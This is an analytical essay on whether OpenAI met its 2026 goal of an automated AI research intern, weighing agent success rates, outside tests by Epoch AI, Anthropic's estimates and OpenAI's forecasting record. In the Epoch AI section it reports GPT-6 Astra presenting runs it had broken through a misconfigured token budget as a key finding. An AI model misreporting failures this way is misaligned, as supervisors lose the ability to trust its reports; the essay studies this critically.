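2. Design research ideas and engineering specifications.
3. Build code and datasets.
4. Run training and evaluations, and keep the hardware and the models that serve users working.
5. Analyse experiments, models, their deployment and other people's research.
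6. Communicate findings, feedback, progress and decisions.

The phases are divided into smaller groups of tasks, with more than sixty tasks in total. For example, the monitoring group within "run" covers watching training runs, catching problems as they appear and getting the run back on course. Splitting the work this finely helps because AI may automate two parts of the same job years apart. Epoch AI also tried to separate out tasks that depend on taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a promising training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them.

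Epoch AI rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 3, it does large parts of the task under close human direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and corrects it, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement. OpenAI's definition of an intern would probably fall around 3 or 4. Epoch AI compiled the task list from earlier literature and brainstorming, and called its ratings quite subjective. It also warned that the list describes how people do research today, so it could miss progress that AI systems make by some other route.

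OpenAI reported how many tokens fell into each category, but not how far agents had automated the tasks. Its rival Anthropic came closer to measuring automation when it estimated that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, according to The Rundown AI. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Token counts don't measure the agents' share of the work. If researchers doubled both the analysis they gave to agents and the analysis they did themselves, the agents' tokens would double while their share of the work stayed the same.

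In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August, agents were producing more tokens in every category, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring runs. The growth in technical help is consistent with the support channel becoming quieter. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the agents' output.

This finding separates an intern from a researcher more clearly than any other in the post, but token counts are a poor measure of influence because decisions take far fewer tokens than code. A researcher could ask an agent which of three ideas to pursue, get a one-paragraph answer and follow it for a month. The exchange would use very few tokens compared with the thousands of lines of code that followed, so agents could have more influence than their tiny share of tokens suggests.

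Statements by OpenAI and its researchers are better evidence that people still did most of the planning. The company wrote that people still choose what it researches, which ideas and results it follows up, and when to scale up, pause or release a system. In interviews for the November follow-up, researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". OpenAI had sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra for the study, and the researchers credited those ideas to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, they said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. The division of work between people and agents may therefore already have begun to change by the time OpenAI published its second set of data.

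### How often the agents succeeded

Success rates are the most relevant measure for the definition of an intern, but they were the hardest for OpenAI to measure. The company used an AI agent to classify researchers' sessions with coding agents by whether the coding agent had done what the researcher asked. OpenAI grouped the tasks by difficulty, using an estimate of how long each would have taken a person. It excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes, and its chart of the trend omitted any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

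From January to July, success rates generally rose across several bands of task length, though OpenAI put no percentages in the text. The rise is believable because use also grew, and people don't usually give more work to a tool that keeps failing. The rates themselves are harder to trust, because an AI judge may accept another agent's confident report that everything worked. The method works best when a session contains something that settles the outcome, such as a passing test, and research often produces nothing like that. Mink similarly says that leaving out uncertain outcomes limits how broadly anyone can interpret the charts.

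Researchers also chose which tasks to delegate, so the success rate could have changed even if the models hadn't. It could have risen as researchers learned what agents were good at, or fallen as they delegated more ambitious tasks. OpenAI did find that they were delegating higher-level and longer tasks over time. Classifying tasks by length removes some of the effect of these choices but not all of it, because two tasks that would each take a person six hours can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent.

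OpenAI acknowledged that, over the previous six months, a person had corrected or redirected the agent at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that it estimated would take a person four to eight hours. Agents therefore succeeded at tasks of this length without help less than half as often as they succeeded overall. If their overall success rate on these tasks had been 60%, for example, the rate without help would have been below 30%. Kahn mistook the four to eight hours for the time the agents spent.

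A count of interventions doesn't measure how much each one mattered. Telling an agent which of two datasets to use takes seconds and may only supply a detail the researcher forgot to mention. Correcting an agent that has misunderstood the experiment for three hours is much more serious, and it requires a researcher who was paying attention. Human interns need both kinds of correction too. The practical question for OpenAI's researchers is whether they can leave an agent alone and do other work. If more than half of the successes on longer tasks needed at least one correction, they often couldn't.

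The November follow-up gave success rates for agents working without any intervention, using an updated method.

| Time a person would need | Success without intervention, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large improvements in seven months. The success rate for the longer tasks nearly tripled, and agents did better in October on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. OpenAI cautioned again that researchers may have changed what they assigned, so better models and better delegation could both be responsible. In both bands, agents working alone still failed more often than they succeeded in October, a month after OpenAI announced its intern.

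These averages also cover kinds of work with very different success rates. EconoTimes reported that between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for model inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users. This doesn't fit the common view that agents are good at code and bad at everything else. Monitoring may be easier because the agent has to notice problems and can often recover from a mistake at the next reading. Serving code has to be correct, run fast on particular hardware, and fit into a large system that other people depend on.

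Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who had submitted at least one request for a task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. This shows that more users were willing to try long tasks, but not whether the agents finished them. The two bands in OpenAI's November comparison stop at eight hours, or one working day, while OpenAI's definition of an intern includes tasks of a few days.

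## Whether the goal announced is the goal that was met

OpenAI probably has the system it defined in September 2026. But that definition is somewhat less demanding than the goal its leaders announced in October 2025, because it covers what the agents can do, not how much they speed up OpenAI's researchers. The published evidence is also thinnest for the most demanding part of the definition, tasks that would take a skilled person a few days.

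| Part of the goal | Before the deadline | Claimed in September 2026 | Evidence OpenAI published by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | None in October 2025; "a few days" of a person's work in March 2026 | Some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Rising success rates, with 4 to 8 hours the longest length in the text; a 78% score on research bugs that took staff hours to days |
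| Autonomy | An "automated" intern; by spring, one that tests specific ideas mostly by itself, with supervision | Well-defined tasks "under human direction" | At least one intervention in over half of successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours |
| Acceleration | "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" | Absent from the definition; a common impression among staff | More code and experiments, fewer requests for technical help, no estimate of the overall speed-up |
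| Compute | "running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs" | Nothing | Agent use in dollars at API prices, no GPU total |

### Eight hours and a few days

The longest tasks discussed in the text of OpenAI's September post would take a person four to eight hours, or at most one working day. "A few days" is presumably 16 to 24 working hours or more. OpenAI didn't report how often agents finished tasks of that length or how many its researchers had assigned. The omission may be innocent, because OpenAI left sparse data out of its trend chart and may have had too few several-day tasks to plot. In that case, though, researchers seldom gave agents the work that distinguishes this intern from an ordinary coding assistant.

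The November figures give a rough estimate of the missing number. In October, agents working without help succeeded on 46% of tasks of two to four hours and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, so doubling the length multiplied the success rate by about 0.76. If each of the next two doublings had the same effect, agents would succeed without help on 0.35 × 0.76², or about 20%, of tasks that would take a person 16 to 32 hours. The same calculation for March gives 4%. The true figures could be quite different, because success may not fall at a steady rate as tasks get longer and because researchers choose what to delegate.

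OpenAI's definition allows human direction, which would raise the rate. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention. If that was also true of longer tasks in October, agents with some help would have finished more than 40% of them. A researcher who delegated a three-day task would then have had a reasonable chance of getting it done with some steering, but would have been unwise to leave the agent unsupervised the whole time.

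It is also unclear how much of the September data describes the intern itself. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, Pachocki called it the automated research intern he had wanted, according to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers. But OpenAI's success rates covered January to July. If Willison is right that staff got the model around the time their spending jumped in late July, those rates mostly describe earlier models and probably understate what Astra can do.

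The best evidence about Astra itself comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety and capability report released with the model. OpenAI tested Astra on 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, which matches 32 bugs out of 41. OpenAI didn't say how many of the bugs had taken days. If ten or more had, Astra must have fixed at least one of them, because it failed on only nine bugs in total.

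Debugging suits an agent because something is definitely broken and much of the work is searching through large amounts of code and logs, which a model can do quickly. OpenAI expected debugging to improve early for roughly this reason, since many debugging tasks don't require building anything new. Designing an experiment to test an idea is a different sort of task, even if it would also take a person two days.

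The system card gives a more dramatic example of long unaided work, from security research. OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser and forbade the supervising experts from giving it any ideas or direction. Using up to 64 subagents, Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that the test version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, which Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat. The 29 hours are running time and can't be compared directly with a person's few days, and it is easy to tell whether an attack works. Still, the result is strong evidence that OpenAI's agents can pursue one difficult technical goal for more than a day.

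### From faster researchers to finished tasks

The change in wording about autonomy is smaller than it looks. In March, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) called the planned intern "autonomous", and by September it was working "under human direction". But in October 2025 Pachocki had used "autonomously" only for the 2028 system, and he had explained on a podcast in the spring that people would give the intern specific ideas and supervise it. The number of interventions would disappoint someone who had read only the word "autonomous", but not someone who had heard that explanation.

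The change on acceleration matters more. In October 2025 Pachocki defined the intern by what it would do for OpenAI's researchers, while the September definition is about finishing tasks. An agent could meet either definition without meeting the other. Suppose an agent completes a three-day task, but a researcher spends a day writing the instructions and two days checking the result. The agent has done an intern's task without saving the researcher any time. Agents that never finish a task longer than an hour could still make researchers much faster by doing hundreds of small jobs.

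OpenAI's evidence for acceleration is mostly about inputs. Gear Live complained that the evidence in the September post was mainly about spending. That is a little unfair, because the post also cited success rates and a quieter support channel, but it is true of the most quoted numbers, dollars of inference and hours of running time, which measure what OpenAI puts into its research. In its November follow-up, OpenAI listed agent use under "Inputs", and lines of code changed and experiments under "Outputs". Even those outputs only indirectly measure what the company wants, which is better models and methods, since a team can change a great deal of code and learn very little.

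Still, the agents are probably speeding up research at least somewhat. Researchers kept giving them more work and posted fewer requests for technical help. In the November survey, the value they placed on the agents implied that one person with agents was worth about 1.7 people without them. Pachocki's word "meaningfully" is a weak requirement that a 25% gain would meet. OpenAI has probably met this part of the goal, but it hasn't shown how large the speedup is.

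### The missing GPU total

OpenAI published nothing in September that can be compared with Altman's "hundreds of thousands of GPUs". The GPU figures in the post are percentage changes in training workloads after new security restrictions.

A rough calculation suggests that the coding agents alone were using far fewer than 200,000 GPUs. If a GPU costs $3 an hour, or $72 a day, the median researcher's $600 a day would pay for about eight GPUs, and the $7,000 at the 90th percentile would pay for nearly 100. Running 200,000 GPUs would cost $14.4 million a day. In a research organisation of 2,000 people, that would average $7,200 each, about as much as the 90th-percentile researcher used in August. The GPU price and the headcount are only illustrations, but they would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion.

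Altman may have meant to include the GPUs that run the experiments agents launch, which the price of inference doesn't cover. If so, the number could well be right. It also wouldn't count against OpenAI if its intern needed fewer chips than planned, since that would make the intern cheaper to run. The omission is a pity mainly because OpenAI could have checked this part of the goal more easily than any other.

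### OpenAI as its own examiner

OpenAI set the goal, defined it, measured the result and announced that it had passed. It could therefore choose a goal it expected to reach and a definition with convenient limits. Gear Live identified three such limits: the tasks are well defined, a human is steering, and the work lasts days rather than months. OpenAI also used its own AI system to judge whether agents had succeeded in private sessions that outsiders couldn't inspect. Even an honest company can pass itself too easily when the people deciding borderline cases want it to succeed.

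Pachocki had already stated the few-days standard publicly by March, but it specified only the length of the tasks. OpenAI could still decide how often an agent had to succeed and how much help it could have, and those choices matter at least as much as task length.

OpenAI also published figures that make its intern look worse, though it could have announced success without them. It disclosed that people had intervened in most of the longer successes and, in November, that agents working alone succeeded on only a quarter of tasks involving inference and serving code. The press predictably picked up the November figure, and Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents "fail 75%" of such tasks. That overstates the failures, because OpenAI's 25% counts only tasks that agents finished without human intervention. The other 75% includes work that an agent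 completed after somebody corrected it.

These awkward figures are a reason to trust the rest of what OpenAI published, but they are less help in judging the unpublished success rate on several-day tasks. They were also partly convenient for OpenAI, because frequent human intervention fit its effort in September to reassure the public that people still direct its research.

The strongest reply comes from outside OpenAI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimates that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success on tasks with checkable answers, which is about the length in OpenAI's definition. Other outside tests used work that is harder to check, and their results are less favorable to the models.

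### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, whose list of research tasks OpenAI had borrowed, tested whether AI could do the jobs of its own staff. One of its researchers, Anson Ho, had tried this in February with his own work, and the models failed every task. In October, Epoch AI published a larger test. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

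In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the models by the standards they would apply to an employee. Each task had a rubric listing what good work should get right, and a model's score was the share of items it satisfied. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand over the task. They counted anything lower as a failure, because somebody would have to reject or fix the work. The models also had to gather the context and use the tools that the job required, which most benchmarks don't require.

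GPT-6 Astra, the model Pachocki had called his intern, scored 65% on average and tied for first place with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on a new round with six recent models, graded by hand. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. No model met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

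The mistakes are more informative than the averages. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A human intern might set the budget too low, but presenting the failures as a finding is more worrying, because a busy supervisor could find the report plausible and never learn that the experiment was broken. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch AI's style, designed a chart that was too crowded to read easily, while a human designer produced a simple one.

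In November, Hong found that models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. OpenAI used an AI agent to judge other agents, so if its judge has the same preference, OpenAI's success rates are too high. OpenAI limited this risk by counting only tasks for which it could find a real outcome, such as whether a job ran.

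This does little damage to OpenAI's claim, because Epoch AI was testing for something harder. It required finished work without a person steering, and it compared the models with employees instead of interns. Most interns would also have their work sent back. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that required judgment, and OpenAI's definition covers only well-defined tasks.

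The finding that no model met the standard on any task is also partly a result of how Epoch AI chose the tasks. In October it removed one, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable version on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models can do leaves the ones they can't. This doesn't make the test unfair, but it does make the result less damning than it sounds.

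A 65% score also doesn't mean that people have 65% less work to do. The models may be satisfying the easier items, and a person has to find the mistakes before fixing them. For an intern that works under supervision, the practical measure is how much time the supervisor has left after checking its work, which neither Epoch AI nor OpenAI has reported.

Epoch AI ran another test in October, InnovationEval, in which agents tried to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The published technique trains a model partly on its own earlier mistakes. The agents could run experiments, and used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. At best, they achieved 15% of the improvement that the human-written technique gave. The test covers only one technique, and an intern by OpenAI's definition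 doesn't have to invent anything. But a reader who took "automated research intern" to mean a system that has good research ideas of its own would be expecting too much.

### An intern but not a mid-career engineer

OpenAI graded the same model on a related question three days before it announced the intern. Its Preparedness Framework is a published policy that sets capability thresholds, and the safeguards each one triggers, in areas including AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold for self-improvement if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a mid-career research engineer as an assistant. In the April 2025 version of the framework, the "Critical" threshold above it is the ability to fully automate AI research.

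OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra did not reach High for self-improvement, though it rated the model High for biological and chemical risks. Astra was also its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity.

The test on 41 research bugs was one of five evaluations behind the self-improvement rating. Astra's 78% was below the score that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability, though the company didn't give that score in the text. The other four evaluations had Astra write low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware, speed up the training of a small language model on a single GPU, improve a small open model within five hours, and enter machine-learning competitions. It generally did well, and beat its predecessor at speeding up training. But OpenAI cautioned that success with a small model doesn't show that Astra can design and operate a frontier-scale training run. The company had also stopped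 using OpenAI-Proof Q&A, the set of hard internal problems on which Manifold's traders had been betting, after a review found that some of the problems were impossible to solve under test conditions.

OpenAI can consistently say that it has an intern but not a mid-career engineer, because an intern is more junior. Its incentives differed between the two judgments, however. It had a reason to be generous about the intern, which it had promised by September, and strict about the High threshold, because crossing it would bring new obligations. The true level of its agents therefore probably lies between the two judgments, and may be a little lower than the first suggests or a little higher than the second.

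By rating Astra below the High threshold, OpenAI also implied that the average of 3.1 agent-workdays per researcher in mid-August was worth less than one day of a good assistant's work. If an agent-workday were worth a day of a competent engineer's time, each researcher would on average have had the equivalent of three engineers, and OpenAI would have been far past the threshold.

### Anthropic's estimate of 26%

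In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task, as Anthropic defines it, is close to OpenAI's idea of an intern's work. But Anthropic estimated how much of the work its models did this way, while OpenAI claimed only that its system can do such work.

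Anthropic's own models provided the ratings behind the estimate, so the objection about self-grading applies here too. The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months could partly reflect where the raters drew the line between helping with a task and leading it. As tasks shift from mostly assisted to mostly led, a small improvement in the model doing them can move a large amount of work across that line.

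Anthropic's estimate of speed is more modest. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote in its August risk report that AI had significantly sped up its internal research, but that it didn't yet believe the speed had doubled. The two estimates are compatible. If 26% of the work took people no time and nothing else changed, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Supervision would reduce that gain, and Claude's help with the other 74% would increase it.

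None of this verifies what happened inside OpenAI. But OpenAI and Anthropic sell models of similar ability and use them for similar research. If Anthropic's models were leading even a tenth of its work in August, it would be surprising if OpenAI had nothing that deserved to be called an intern.

### How much of the goal OpenAI met

On the narrow reading, OpenAI needed a system that could complete some well-defined research tasks, including a few that would take a skilled person days, while a researcher chose the tasks and corrected its mistakes. It almost certainly had one by 6 September. The debugging results and METR's time horizons both support this, and the definition doesn't require the system to succeed most of the time.

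A stricter version of the goal would require an intern that usually finishes tasks of a few days with only light supervision. OpenAI probably didn't have that in September. A month later, its agents still failed, when working alone, on most tasks that would take a person between half a day and a day. FutureSearch's 43% for its own milestone, which required an autonomous system, looks, if anything, slightly generous.

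The reading of the goal closest to Pachocki's words in October 2025 is that the system would meaningfully accelerate OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI has probably met the goal in this sense, which is the one that matters most to anyone worried about the pace of AI development. But the evidence consists of usage figures, a survey and the impressions of OpenAI's staff, and the speed-up could be anywhere from slight to nearly double.

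OpenAI could remove much of the remaining doubt by adding one row to its November comparison. The row would show the success rate, with and without human help, on tasks that take a person 16 to 24 hours, and the number of tasks used to calculate it.

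## How much one kept deadline counts, given OpenAI's record

OpenAI probably met its intern goal as it defined it in September 2026. How far that should raise confidence in the March 2028 date depends partly on how often the company has met its other deadlines. OpenAI has made so many announcements that anyone could make its record look good or bad by choosing which ones to count, so the rule for choosing cases has to come first.

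A reasonable rule is to count every statement in the October 2025 livestream that had a date and an outcome outsiders could check. Altman and Pachocki made these statements within the same hour, before they could know which would come true. The record below also includes OpenAI's dated research goals since 2023, mainly a July 2023 plan for controlling superintelligent AI and some predictions Altman published in June 2025.

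The rule excludes several predictions that OpenAI's leaders made to viewers. Pachocki expected a model in 2026 that would be dramatically better at writing than GPT-4.5, and Altman expected "huge steps forward in model capability" within six months, but neither gave a way to measure the improvement. Altman also guessed that Atlas, the company's web browser, would reach Windows in "some number of months", a prediction that could hardly turn out false. Leaving these out probably makes the record look slightly worse, because OpenAI could have called most of them successes.

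### The four-year plan for alignment

The oldest and most ambitious goal comes from OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). The company set out to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years, and pledged 20% of the computing power it had already secured. Unlike the 2025 goals, this one made outsiders the judges, though the test was loose. OpenAI wrote in a footnote that solving the problem included convincing the machine learning and safety community that it had been solved.

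The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI hasn't missed the date yet. But less than a year after announcing the team responsible for the goal, OpenAI disbanded it. The team's two leaders had just left. Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) that half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to the promised 20%, and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips. One of them said nobody had ever explained how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing for three years and most of it in the fourth.

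When OpenAI disbanded the team, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that they wanted to put more emphasis on testing models in development and less on theoretical ways to make future models safe, so the decision doesn't prove that OpenAI had given up on the problem. But in its September 2026 post, OpenAI admitted that it didn't yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI". With ten months left, it is far from convincing outside experts that it has a solution. AI progress in 2026 was fast enough that OpenAI could still succeed, but it is far more likely to miss the deadline.

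The plan also contained an early version of the March 2028 target. OpenAI meant to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" first, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up the researcher's work, so the researcher had to exist before July 2027. By October 2025, OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher was March 2028, at least eight months later. OpenAI wrote in September that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated alignment researcher, though the two systems aren't identical.

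So a similar goal moved back by at least eight months over about 28 months. If it kept slipping at that rate, the automated researcher would arrive in about March 2029, a year late. Two dates are weak evidence of a trend, and nobody at OpenAI described the new date as a postponement. Still, the earlier date makes the exactness of "March 2028" less impressive.

### Discoveries larger than the forecast

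In June 2025, Altman predicted in *The Gentle Singularity* that 2026 would likely bring systems that could "figure out novel insights", and that 2027 might bring robots that could do tasks in the real world. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this bold in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, with reservations about the word "may" and about what the terms meant.

In the livestream four months later, Altman thought it plausible that models would begin to make "small discoveries" in 2026 and medium or even larger ones by 2028. In his written recap, as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, he called the 2028 discoveries "big ones". Nine days after the livestream, OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that it expected "very small discoveries" in 2026, which was a more confident forecast than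 Altman's but of smaller discoveries.

The actual discoveries were substantial. On 8 September 2026, two days after OpenAI announced its research intern, its mathematicians said that 10,000 AI agents under their direction had found a singularity in the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The finding means that the equations can sometimes "blow up". Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that this settled one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, each of which has carried a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute since 2000.

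Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Euronews' headline, *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026), was typical of the general press. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step of an argument. The next day, according to Williams' *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026), a group of independent mathematicians announced that several proof checkers had confirmed the proof.

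OpenAI's forecast for 2026 therefore came true, and so did its forecast for 2028, more than a year early. But OpenAI expected small discoveries and got two of the most famous results in mathematics, so it would be odd to call its forecasting accurate. The error is encouraging for the March 2028 target in one respect, because the people who chose that date have recently underestimated AI. But an error that large also means their sense of the pace is rough, and they could just as well overestimate progress in AI research. A computer can't check whether a research idea is worth pursuing the way it can check a proof line by line.

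### Adult mode and GPT-4o

The livestream included only one product date that outsiders could check. A viewer asked when in December ChatGPT's adult mode, which would allow erotic content for adults, would arrive. Altman replied that he didn't know exactly when in December it would ship. The December date was still more definite than anything he or Pachocki told viewers about research, and it was at most about two months away.

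OpenAI missed its original deadline for launching erotic content in ChatGPT. The company moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026 and then, in March, postponed it without setting a new date. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives several reasons. Models that OpenAI had trained to avoid sexual content were hard to retrain safely, and some of their output described illegal acts. The company's system for estimating users' ages was wrong about one time in ten. Advisers worried about users' mental health, and some investors thought the feature would earn too little to justify the risk to OpenAI's reputation. On 6 September, the day OpenAI announced its intern, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, still gave no launch date.

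Altman's answer about GPT-4o, an older model with devoted users, is different because it expressed an intention. He told viewers that OpenAI had "no plans to sunset 4o", but he wouldn't promise to keep it forever. Three months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the model left ChatGPT on that date, although developers could still use it through OpenAI's API.

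A company can honestly have no plans in October and make some in January, so this isn't a failed forecast, but it does show how quickly OpenAI's plans can change. That matters for March 2028 because Pachocki presented both research dates as the company's plans at the time.

| Statement | Made | Due | Outcome by early December 2026 | Source for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Research** | | | | |
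| Solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment | July 2023 | July 2027 | Not due; team disbanded in May 2024, problem unsolved in September 2026 | Kahn; OpenAI |
| Systems that can "figure out novel insights" ("likely") | June 2025 | 2026 | Came true | Quanta Magazine |
| Robots that can do real-world tasks ("may") | June 2025 | 2027 | Not due | None yet |
| "quite capable AI research interns" | October 2025 | September 2026 | Success announced on 6 September, by OpenAI's own measurements | OpenAI |
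| AI begins to make "small discoveries" ("plausible") | October 2025 | 2026 | Came true, with much larger discoveries | Quanta Magazine; Williams |
| Medium or larger discoveries | October 2025 | 2028 | Came true in September 2026 | Quanta Magazine |
| "fully automated AI researcher" | October 2025 | March 2028 | Not due; OpenAI reports "strong progress" | OpenAI |
| **Product** | | | | |
| Adult mode in ChatGPT | October 2025 | December 2025 | Missed; shelved in March 2026 | The Next Web; A Crítica |
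| **Intention, not a forecast** | | | | |
| "no plans to sunset 4o" | October 2025 | None | Removed from ChatGPT in February 2026 | OpenAI |

### Whether research dates are more reliable

Every research forecast that has come due has come true, at least by OpenAI's account, while OpenAI missed its only product date. The three forecasts about discoveries and insights are one prediction in different words, so the record contains about two independent research successes and one product failure. That is weak evidence that research dates are more reliable, because if both kinds were equally reliable and exactly one of the three had to fail, it would be the product date a third of the time. If OpenAI misses its alignment goal next July, as seems likely, the research record will be two out of three.

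There are still decent reasons to expect internal research systems to fare differently from products. A product has to work and also satisfy lawyers, investors and the public, while fewer people could stop a system built for OpenAI's own researchers. Adult mode failed partly for technical reasons and partly because OpenAI decided it wasn't worth the trouble. OpenAI could also decide against the automated researcher if it came to think that using it was unsafe.

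The difference may also come from who judged whether each target was met. Millions of users could see that ChatGPT had no adult mode in December, and OpenAI could not have hidden that with careful wording. Nobody outside OpenAI could see whether it had a research intern. Outsiders have thoroughly checked only one of the research forecasts, the one about discoveries, and it passed easily. That forecast is therefore better evidence of OpenAI's judgment than the intern is, though the intern gets the company much more attention.

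### Working through the inference

A kept deadline is strong evidence of reliable planning only if an unreliable planner would probably have missed it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the point exact. Let R be the claim that OpenAI's research planning is reliable, meaning that it usually reaches its dated research goals as outsiders would understand them. Let D be the event that OpenAI declares success on time. Then:

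P(R given D) = P(D given R) × P(R) / [P(D given R) × P(R) + P(D given not R) × P(not R)]

The numbers that follow are illustrations, not estimates from data. Suppose that before September you thought there was a 30% chance that OpenAI's planning was reliable. If it was, OpenAI would very probably declare success, say with a chance of 95%. If it wasn't, OpenAI might still declare success, because it could set an easy goal, interpret the goal generously or be carried along by progress across the industry. Put that chance at 60%. Then:

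P(R given D) = (0.95 × 0.30) / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.70) = 0.285 / 0.705 ≈ 40%

Confidence rises by about ten percentage points. Now suppose that a strict outside examiner had decided whether OpenAI had met the goal, and that an unreliable planner would have had only a 30% chance of passing:

P(R given D) = 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.30 × 0.70) = 0.285 / 0.495 ≈ 58%

The same kept deadline would then have moved opinion nearly three times as far. In practice, a strict examiner would sometimes fail a reliable planner too. If that lowered the 95% to 80%, the result would be about 53%, still much better than 40%. OpenAI gave up a good deal of credibility by not arranging for an outside examiner, especially if its planning really was good.

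An announcement of failure would have been much stronger evidence than the announcement of success, because even an unreliable planner would probably have met the date. On the original numbers, a reliable planner had a 5% chance of missing it and an unreliable one had a 40% chance. After a miss, the probability that OpenAI's planning was reliable would have dropped from 30% to (0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.70), or about 5%.

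The answer also depends on the starting probability, which the record is too short to settle. Someone impressed by the discoveries might start at 50%, while someone who remembers the alignment team's missing chips might start below 30%. The table keeps the 95% fixed and varies the other two numbers.

| Chance that an unreliable planner declares success | Starting from 30% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
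| 60% | 40% | 61% |
| 40% | 50% | 70% |
| 30% | 58% | 76% |

### A company aiming at its own target

OpenAI could help make its own forecast come true by assigning people and chips to it. Altman called the two research goals the "core thrust" of the company's research program. In March 2026, in the same week that it shelved adult mode, OpenAI also shut down its video app Sora, which used a lot of computing power relative to its revenue. The Next Web reported that the company planned to move resources into robotics and autonomous software agents. The intern goal presumably benefited from choices like these.

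This weakens the kept deadline as evidence that OpenAI is good at prediction. It matters less if you only want to know whether an automated researcher will exist by March 2028, because OpenAI can keep directing resources at that goal too, and a company that reliably achieves what it funds can meet its targets without being good at forecasting.

But control over resources hasn't always been enough. OpenAI controlled the compute it had promised to its alignment team, and by Kahn's account the team didn't get it. It also controlled whether adult mode would ship. The kept deadline may mostly show that automating research is one of the goals OpenAI backs in practice, and nothing since October 2025 suggests that it has lost interest. It is harder to judge what money can buy, because more engineers and chips help when a project mostly combines known methods but help less predictably when a method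 is missing.

OpenAI also controls the wording of its targets. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reported that Altman and Pachocki had softened the 2028 goal in a later blog post, writing that by March 2028 the company "may have a significant fraction" of its research done by AI systems in tandem with its own researchers. A quarter could count as a significant fraction. In September 2026, OpenAI again referred to an "automated AI researcher", but one that works "under human supervision".

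None of these versions is unreasonable, and people might well prefer the softer one. But with several versions in use, OpenAI is more likely to be able to declare some kind of success in March 2028 than to have the fully automated researcher that Pachocki described in the livestream. Unless the company chooses one version and names a test for it, meeting the second deadline will be hard to interpret for the same reason as meeting the first.

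### Progress that carried every company

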